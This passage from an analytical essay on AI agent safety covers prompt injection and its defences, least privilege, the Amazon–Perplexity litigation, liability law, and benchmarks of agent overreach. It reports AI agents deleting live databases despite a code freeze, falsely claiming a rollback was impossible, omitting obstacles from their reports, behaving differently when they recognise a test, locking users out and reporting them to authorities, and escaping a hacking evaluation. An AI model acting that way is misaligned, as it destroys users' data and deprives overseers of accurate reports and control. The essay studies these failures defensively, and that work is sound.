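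The evidence on annoyance is indirect. In the tests of active help, many people liked unasked advice if it was competent and well timed, so interruption alone may not be the problem. But a user can't ignore a blocked command the way she can ignore advice, so someone who tolerates suggestions may still be furious when a program overrules her.

The objection about unknown goals seems the most serious, and tests of the language model Claude Opus 4 illustrate it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the model describes simulations in which its users appeared to be involved in serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one simulation it found signs of fraud in a drug company's clinical trial and e-mailed the US Food and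 Drug Administration.

This goes further than Weld and Etzioni's idea of vigilance, which meant protecting users from themselves, because the agent was protecting patients from its users. The test instructions encouraged bold action, so this is not evidence that agents often do the same in ordinary use. But the agent clearly acted against the people it worked for, believing it was doing good.

The agent came across the evidence while doing its assigned work, not by constantly watching the user. A user who was locked out of her own systems or reported to a regulator would be much more than annoyed, particularly if she was innocent. The main difficulty was that the agent didn't know the goals of the people involved. An agent that reads a few documents can't tell whether the company's lawyers are already investigating, whether the figures are test data, or whether someone has planted the files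 to provoke it. Anthropic similarly warned that such interventions could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

The threshold for reporting someone should therefore be very high, since a false accusation is hard to take back. An agent that suspects fraud has other choices with a much smaller L. It can stop work, explain why, and ask. If it suspects the person it would ask, it can still refuse to continue. Refusing keeps it from helping with the fraud but doesn't protect the patients if the fraud is real, which would violate Asimov's rule about inaction. Refusing is usually still the better choice for an agent that knows so little about the people around it, because a mistaken refusal wastes some of the user's time, while a mistaken report could get her fired.

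## Whose instructions and whose permission

A user who tells an agent to book a flight decides only part of what it is allowed to do. The agent will read web pages that strangers wrote, use her accounts and money, and place an order with a company that may not want automated customers. Its authority depends on whose instructions it should follow, what it may use, whether the other parties have agreed, and who is responsible for the result. Even if the user has given a clear order and a valid password, the airline's terms may forbid bookings by software.

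### When text becomes an order

Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to summarize a web page with a lemon cake recipe. The page's author has added a line telling AI assistants to finish with a joke about ducks. The agent summarizes the recipe and adds the joke. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The joke is harmless, but the agent followed a stranger's instruction, and it may also have access to the user's mail.

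In softbot terms, reading a page is a sensor's job and should change only what the agent knows, but here it also triggered an effector and changed what the agent did. Rodney, the UNIX softbot, was partly protected from this because its goals came from its user, while the output of its sensors was stored as facts. It could count the words in a file containing "delete everything" with no risk of carrying out that command. A false fact could still mislead Rodney, as when a directory listed the wrong address for Mitchell, but it could not give Rodney a new goal.

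A language model receives the user's request and the web page as text in the same context, and has to judge which parts are instructions. *PlanGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, attributes these agents' weakness to this mixing of instructions with outside material.

### The confused deputy

Programs had a related problem long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into code the computer can run, had permission to write in a directory called SYSX because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named BILL. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler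 did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the company and the user, with authority from each. It needed the company's authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

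Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies something and authorizes its holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for her own file. She had no capability for BILL, so she could not give the compiler one. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a similar approach in UNIX. A launcher program with limited access opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to look up a name that the user supplied.

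An agent that reads a stranger's web page and can send the user's mail is in a position similar to the compiler's. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security company, recommends capabilities for web agents for this reason. But Hardy's solution relied on a compiler that always used the right token for each job. A language model with separate capabilities for reading and sending mail may still send a message because of something it read. Capabilities limit the damage an injection can do, but they don't stop the model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

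### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google did this with its Gemini models. A model trained only on handwritten attacks that worked against an earlier version may fail against new ones, because people can write only so many by hand. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much broader range of attacks and scenarios.

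Training makes models more resistant to prompt injection but not immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had a limited number of attempts and 66% when it had the maximum number. The attacker was strong and persistent, so these figures don't show how often an injection in an ordinary web page would succeed.

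Developers can also mark untrusted outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, a method called spotlighting. Other defences try to remove suspicious text before the model reads it, or check each action before it runs. These defences often did well in tests because the attacks were fixed in advance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past twelve recent ones, including spotlighting.

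Filters can also make an agent less useful. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the directions in her landlord's e-mail about returning the keys. A filter that removes every instruction from incoming mail would remove the directions the agent needs. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a trade-off between coarse filters, which block useful information, and permissive ones, which let attacks through. Its method compares each proposed action with a reference that changes as the task proceeds. In its tests, attacks rarely succeeded, and agents remained almost as useful as they were without an attack.

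CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, relies less on the model's judgment. It separates the planning from the untrusted text:

1. One language model sees the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the outside material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. It cannot call any tools.
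3. An ordinary program runs the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, this program checks the record against a policy. For example, it may refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a web page.

In the cake recipe example, the second model could still put the duck joke in the summary, because the plan has it write text. But the web page could not add a step that sends mail, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the page. Rodney similarly separates goals from facts, but CaMeL also tracks which facts came from strangers.

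Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL offers a guarantee that the other defences lack, but only against attacks that its policies cover. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that CaMeL's plans are in a restricted form of Python, a programming language with features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

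"PlanGuard" also gives planning to a component that cannot see outside material, then compares the agent's proposed actions with that component's plan. It reports that no attack succeeded on InjecAgent, a standard set of test cases, and that the defence rarely blocked a legitimate action. This is a good result, but the defence's own designers produced it, using attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The separation is better evidence that the defence works, because an attacker cannot influence a planner that never reads the attacker's text. Any later stage that judges whether an unexpected action fits the user's intent may be easier to fool.

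A fixed plan can also be a poor one. If the chosen flight sells out, the agent has to replan using what the airline's website now shows. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents need to replan, and acknowledges that this lets untrusted data influence the plan again. It proposes a separate component to approve plans and policies, and another to enforce the policies. Like Rodney, such agents work where nobody can foresee every contingency, so an agent kept safe by a fixed plan will fail at some of the jobs people want agents to do.

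"On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection" defines what a successful defence would achieve by comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safety monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Suppose a user asks for a report to be sent to an address on a colleague's web page. Both agents send it there, so that is part of the task. If only the real agent also forwards the user's inbox, the injection has changed what the agent did. With this comparison, there is no need to list separately everything the agent may disclose. It doesn't show that the plan was sensible, because both agents would carry out the same plan even if it were foolish.

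### What the agent may touch

No model reliably ignores injected instructions, so it matters how much an agent can do if it obeys one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". UNIX makes this difficult because a program normally gets all the permissions of the person who runs it. A softbot meant only to compress large files at midnight could, by default, also read that person's mail and delete her thesis.

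Developers can limit an agent's access in two main ways. They can give it a task-scoped credential, which is a password or digital token that works only for particular actions and expires when the task should be over. They can also run it in a sandbox, an environment where it can reach only certain files and network addresses.

A user might tell an agent, "Book me a return flight from Seattle to Boston for a conference on 10–12 March, and a hotel near it, for no more than $1,200." The agent could do this in three stages.

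| Stage | What it needs to read | What it needs to write | What it needs to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The user's free and busy times for 9–13 March; public fares and hotel pages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Book | The chosen flight and hotel; her legal name, date of birth and contact details | One flight booking and one hotel booking | Up to $1,200, with a temporary card number that expires that night |
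| Record | The two confirmations | Two new calendar entries | Nothing |

At no stage does it need her old mail, the details of her other appointments, her usual card number or permission to delete anything.

The stages also help against prompt injection. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent that books travel needs all three, but not at the same time. While it searches, it reads strangers' web pages but has little information about the user beyond her dates and destination. When it books, it has her date of birth, but it can work from a short form containing the flight number, hotel and price, with no free text from the web. A dishonest hotel page might still lead the agent to choose a bad hotel, but it could not obtain her date of birth, because the agent would not have it yet.

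Real services often don't let users divide permissions this finely. Permission to read mail may cover the whole mailbox, even though the agent needs only two confirmations. The user could avoid this by having the confirmations sent to a separate address. Access to her airline account may let the agent cancel her other trips as well as book this one, in which case booking as a guest would be safer.

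Narrow permissions also have a drawback for the user. If the airline cancels the flight a week later, the agent cannot rebook it, because its card number has expired. It has to ask the user for new permission, and she may be asleep. A user who wants the agent to handle emergencies has to give it some authority it usually won't need.

"Operationalizing CaMeL" notes that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still lead the agent to send private data in a plausible message. The sandbox checks whether the agent may send mail, while CaMeL checks where the contents came from, so the two work better together. Similarly, an agent on a company's cloud computer cannot reach the files on the user's laptop unless she connects them, but it can still do as much damage in her online accounts as her permissions allow.

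It also matters who enforces a limit. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026 against the AI company Perplexity. The plaintiffs allege that after users switched off access to their browsing history, its Comet browser kept sending the company the full address of each page they visited. No court has ruled on the claim, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November. Whatever the outcome, a setting works only if the company's software follows it, while an agent can't use a credential it never received, even if the company breaks its promises.

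### Whether the other parties agree

A user can let an agent use her account, but she may not be able to give it permission to use somebody else's website. Web programmers met this problem in the early 1990s, when automated programs began to overload servers. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993), Martijn Koster urged programmers to identify their robots, give contact details and avoid making too many requests. In 1994 he proposed the robots exclusion convention, under which a site's owner publishes a file called `robots.txt` that lists the parts of the site automated visitors should avoid.

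The convention depends on cooperation, since a robot can ignore the file. The formal standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2022, specifies that the rules are not a form of access authorization. It is unclear how well a convention for crawlers, which collect pages from many sites, fits a program that visits one shop for one customer. David Eichmann's *Ethical Web Agents* (1994) argued that agents that create a service raise different ethical concerns from agents that act for a particular person.

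Some owners went to court. In 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, to stop sending automated queries to eBay without permission. The judge relied on the old law of trespass to goods. The current dispute over shopping agents began under a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s to deal with hacking.

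Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 after Comet continued to shop there.

Amazon argued that the customer's permission was not enough. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held in that case that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Amazon also argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own, because Perplexity's servers directed them. To show harm, Amazon pointed to security risks and to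 the chance that the Assistant would choose a worse price or delivery method.

Much of the argument was about identification. A browser tells each site what kind of program it is by sending a short text called a user-agent string. Koster's guidelines had recommended that robots use this string to identify themselves. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity, within 24 hours, released an update to evade it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

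Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It argued that the software had no intentions apart from the user's and that no Perplexity computer entered Amazon's servers. It also said that passwords stayed on the user's computer, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

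Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping agents, while Perplexity's product is worth less if shops can refuse it. But a shop can have a fair reason to want to know when it is dealing with software, even if it also wants to sell advertising. A string identifying Perplexity's agent would also let Amazon block it. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore favour shops, unless another rule limited when shops could block them.

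In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. As MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports, the judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban. Writing for the court, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, gave several reasons:

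- The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The Assistant is a tool and not a person.
- On the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the help of the Assistant. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.
- The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts interpret its ambiguities in the defendant's favour.
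- Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

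This was a narrow victory for agents. Smith decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence then before the court, and expressly left open cases in which a company exercises more control over its agent. Comet runs on the user's computer, and only the browser communicates directly with Amazon. The outcome might be different for an agent such as Meta's Muse, which works from a cloud computer, because a computer that the user does not own would contact the shop.

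Smith also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon soon did so, blocking Muse in September and showing customers a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse could use the passwords without seeing them.

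Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on the same day as the reports about Muse. At a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed part of the amended case but let Amazon proceed with claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

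### Who answers for the result

If the travel agent books the wrong week, the airline will probably still expect payment. The main US rules predate language-model agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The user therefore can't escape a booking merely because software made it without her knowledge.

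The official comments to the act treat an electronic agent as a tool, and generally hold the person who uses a tool responsible for its results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and act more autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In law, an "agent" is normally a person or organization with duties to the one it represents. A softbot is an agent only in the computer science sense, so the user cannot sue it for breaking those duties.

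Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake she makes in dealing with another party's electronic agent if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. For example, she may be able to cancel if she types 11 tickets instead of 1 and the airline's system charges her at once without a confirmation page.

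This probably won't help if her own agent orders 11 tickets. The section refers to an error "made by the individual", and an airline could argue that she made none. Her lawyer could reply that the agent is her tool, so its error is hers, just as a slip of her finger would be. Even if a court accepted this, the section wouldn't help her if the booking site showed a confirmation page, as many do, and the agent clicked through it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which gives her a better chance if the airline knew or should have known that the order was wrong.

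A company is also unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its program. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

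The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave advice and could not issue a refund or a ticket. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to a program that acts, because the customer has even less chance to check what the program does.

California has put a similar principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

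The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of personal data as well as injury and damage to property. A user whose softbot deletes her family photographs might have a claim if she can show that the software was defective and that she lost money as a result. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

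In 2017, more than twenty years after his group began work on softbots, Etzioni proposed three broader rules, which are listed in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017). Under these proposals, an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from its source. The rules concern what people may do with a system and who is responsible if it goes wrong, whereas the constraints in the First Law paper were for the softbot itself to follow.

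His second rule supports Amazon's demand that shopping agents identify themselves, though it would not necessarily let Amazon turn them away. The first rule is harder to apply because it is not always clear who the operator is. With Comet, it could be the user who requested the purchase or the company whose servers determined each click. The Ninth Circuit chose the user, but only on the question of who had "accessed" a computer under the CFAA. Smith noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including for negligence and other civil wrongs.

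If an agent is only the user's tool, its developer is harder to sue for hacking, but the user breaks the shop's terms and owes the money. That is reasonable when the agent does what she asked, but less so when the developer's model misreads a date she gave correctly, since only the developer could have improved the model. A court might then hold the user to her contract with the airline and let her recover the loss from the developer, but the developer's terms of service may limit what she can claim.

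Prompt injection makes the allocation harder still. Suppose text on a hotel's page causes the agent to buy a $300 gift card that the user never wanted. The seller of the card may be innocent, and the author of the text may be impossible to find. US rules on electronic payments limit a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers from her bank account, but generally not when she gave her card or code to the person who made the transfer. The bank could plausibly argue that this exception applies because the user gave the agent her card. The user could plausibly reply that the agent is not a person, and that the person behind the injected text never received the card.

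## Evidence from tests and accidents

An agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it and its user has no bad intent. Researchers test for this by giving agents innocent-looking tasks on machines where a mistake does no real damage. Users' posts and news reports describe what happens on real machines, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and made public.

### From imitation tools to whole desktops

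ToolEmu, a test from 2023, gave agents requests that left out something important. When an agent called a tool, a second language model simulated it by writing a plausible result. This makes it easy to try an agent on many tools, but the simulated result may include an effect that the real tool would not have.

OS-Harm (2025) tested computer-use agents, covering malicious requests, prompt injection and the agents' own mistakes. It used language models as judges because fixed rules cannot account for everything an agent might do on a desktop.

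In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) argued that agents tend to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible in context. They call this "blind goal-directedness" and see it as a problem beyond occasional mistakes. Their test, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks that run on virtual machines (simulated computers with real desktop programs). A language model, o4-mini, read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent meant to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried this out. The table gives the averages for nine models.

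| Kind of task (30 of each) | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that appears only in context | Post the contents of a text file as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request | Run "a script" that tidies a directory, when there are two and the wrong choice deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
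| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The last kind has the lowest completion rate partly because nearly half of its tasks are impossible. Small models also completed few tasks of any kind. Llama 3.2 11B showed bad intentions in 88.8% of tasks but carried them out in only 17.7%, so it looked safe mainly because it was incompetent. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of bad intentions, at 63.3%.

An instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced that figure to 21.1%. It helped most other models less, and reflection did not always change what an agent did. After a similar instruction, o4-mini wrote that full access for everyone was insecure and suggested a safer setting, but then typed the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but tried to create it because the user had asked.

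The judge was reasonably accurate. It agreed about 94% of the time with three of the researchers, who labelled 48 runs by hand, though all 48 runs came from one model. The choice of tasks is a bigger reason for caution. The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably brought out the behaviour, so 80.8% measures how agents respond to tasks designed to elicit it. Developers have also replaced most of the models since.

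### Doing more than the user asked

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary requests, each of which an agent could complete without doing anything the user had not authorized. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

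Their test, OverEager-Bench, has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. An action counted against the agent if it went beyond what the request authorized and either changed something or read something sensitive, such as a stored password. The researchers identified these actions by applying fixed rules to a log of what the agent did and to copies of the files from before and after the run. The table shows the share of runs with at least one such action for the three models that they tried in all four programming agents.

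| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the difference must come largely from the software around the model, which provides the tools and determines when the agent stops to ask. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to the fact that it asks before it continues. Asking did not seem to make it less useful, since it completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 70–74% for the other three, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

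The researchers switched off the agents' permission checks, so these rates do not apply to a user who approves every command. The rules were also somewhat too strict. A person who reviewed 50 runs found that the rules had missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

The wording of a request matters too. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, the researchers compared requests that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical requests that did not. Without the statement, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. GLM-4.6's rate rose from zero to 17.1%, but the effect on that model was only 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, where other details of the scenarios also varied. Stating the limits is therefore worth doing but is not a dependable safeguard. A test whose prompts state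 the limits can also make an agent look safer than it will be with a user who just types "tidy this up".

### Finishing the job and doing damage

An agent can finish a job and still cause damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harmful success". A user who sees that the job is finished may not look for the damage. In the paper's example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same lines again if she runs it twice. The agent's script merges the files correctly, but it prevents duplicates by emptying the file it copied from, which destroys the user's original.

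This is the loophole in Weld and Etzioni's constraint about backups, which forbids deleting an unarchived file but not emptying it.

Chen and colleagues built their test largely automatically:

1. An agent performs an ordinary task that requires a shell script.
2. A second model makes a small, innocent change to the request and writes a program to detect one particular kind of damage.
3. The agent attempts the changed task. If it succeeds and also causes the damage, the researchers keep the task. If not, the second model revises it, up to a limit of five versions.
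4. Language models score the 1,046 surviving tasks for quality, and the best 150 become the benchmark.

The researchers then tried four stronger models that had not been used to build the test. Two programs, rather than a model, judged these runs, one checking whether the job was done and the other checking for the damage.

| Model | Job done | Done, with damage | Done, without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
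| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These figures are alarming, but they don't mean that half of ordinary jobs end in damage, because every task in the benchmark had already led a weaker model to do damage. They do show that stronger models often repeat weaker models' mistakes, and that a high success rate is no evidence of safety. The search gives a slightly better idea of how fragile the weaker agents were. The first change to a request produced harmful success in 16% of attempts when one model proposed the changes and 21% when another did, though both models were looking for changes that would lead to harm.

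Some of the tasks are probably flawed. Reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 to be valid, but agreed with each other only moderately. On the other hand, each damage program checks for one kind of harm, and only in the final state, so it would miss a file that an agent exposed for a minute and then protected again.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. These results are self-reported, and outsiders often can't repeat the tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that both models more often omit obstacles they met from reports on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of having completed a task. The companies used different tests, so these results don't show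 which company's models are more honest. They also don't measure how often the models take destructive actions.

Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when OpenAI was evaluating it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test results will understate the harm it does in ordinary use.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope or disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permissions (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

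Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Before expanding its own use of the model, the company built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. The omitted obstacles suggest that OpenAI has not fully solved the reporting problem.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was partway through a 12-day experiment with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for its users. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It nevertheless deleted the production database, which held the project's real data. Qu and colleagues report that more than 1,200 records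 were lost.

The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try things out, but it could also change the live database. The freeze and the instruction were text for the model to follow, and no other program enforced them.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and may produce what a person would plausibly say in that position.

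The agent also told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. He later posted that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work" (quoted by LatestLY). Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident database, reports permanent data loss. Its summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Lemkin's own post is the better source. The Stack quotes text, apparently Replit's, indicating that a rollback includes database changes. If so, the agent could have looked up the right answer.

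Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Separating the databases is the most reassuring change because it does not depend on the model following instructions.

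### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the company's live database and recent backups, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem itself, using an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The token was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. With one call, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for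 confirmation.

Accounts conflict on whether a command prompted the deletion. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but it also quotes the agent's reply to the founder, Jer Crane, that "you never asked me to delete anything". The second version seems more likely, because Crane published that reply and Techzine also reports that the agent made the deletion unprompted.

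The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the rule as quoted was about Git commands. A guardrail that enforced that exact wording would have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, by Jacobs, describes how the company began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Meanwhile, some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

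Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. The technical facts support him, since a confirmation step or a separate backup would have prevented most of the loss. But he had contacted lawyers and had a reason to emphasize other companies' mistakes. His own company had let the agent work where it could reach the token.

### Other losses in 2026

Antipov (2026) reports a similar mistake in July by a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. The title, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), is the agent's admission. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the danger of giving an agent unlimited rights.

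Two other reports concern deleted files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation against Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. Both outlets present the deletions as claims, so these reports are weaker evidence than the Replit and PocketOS cases.

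In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. They compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends. The agents were supposed to practise hacking only inside the evaluation.

### Which causes the 1994 constraints would have caught

These accidents usually had more than one cause.

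| Case | Wrong belief about the system | Goal pursued past a stated limit | Excess access | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not clear | Yes, the code freeze | Yes, to the live database | Yes, about the rollback |
| PocketOS | Yes, that the deletion would affect only staging | Partly, since the rule named Git | Yes, through the token | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, that the database was for testing | Not known | Yes, unlimited rights | None reported |
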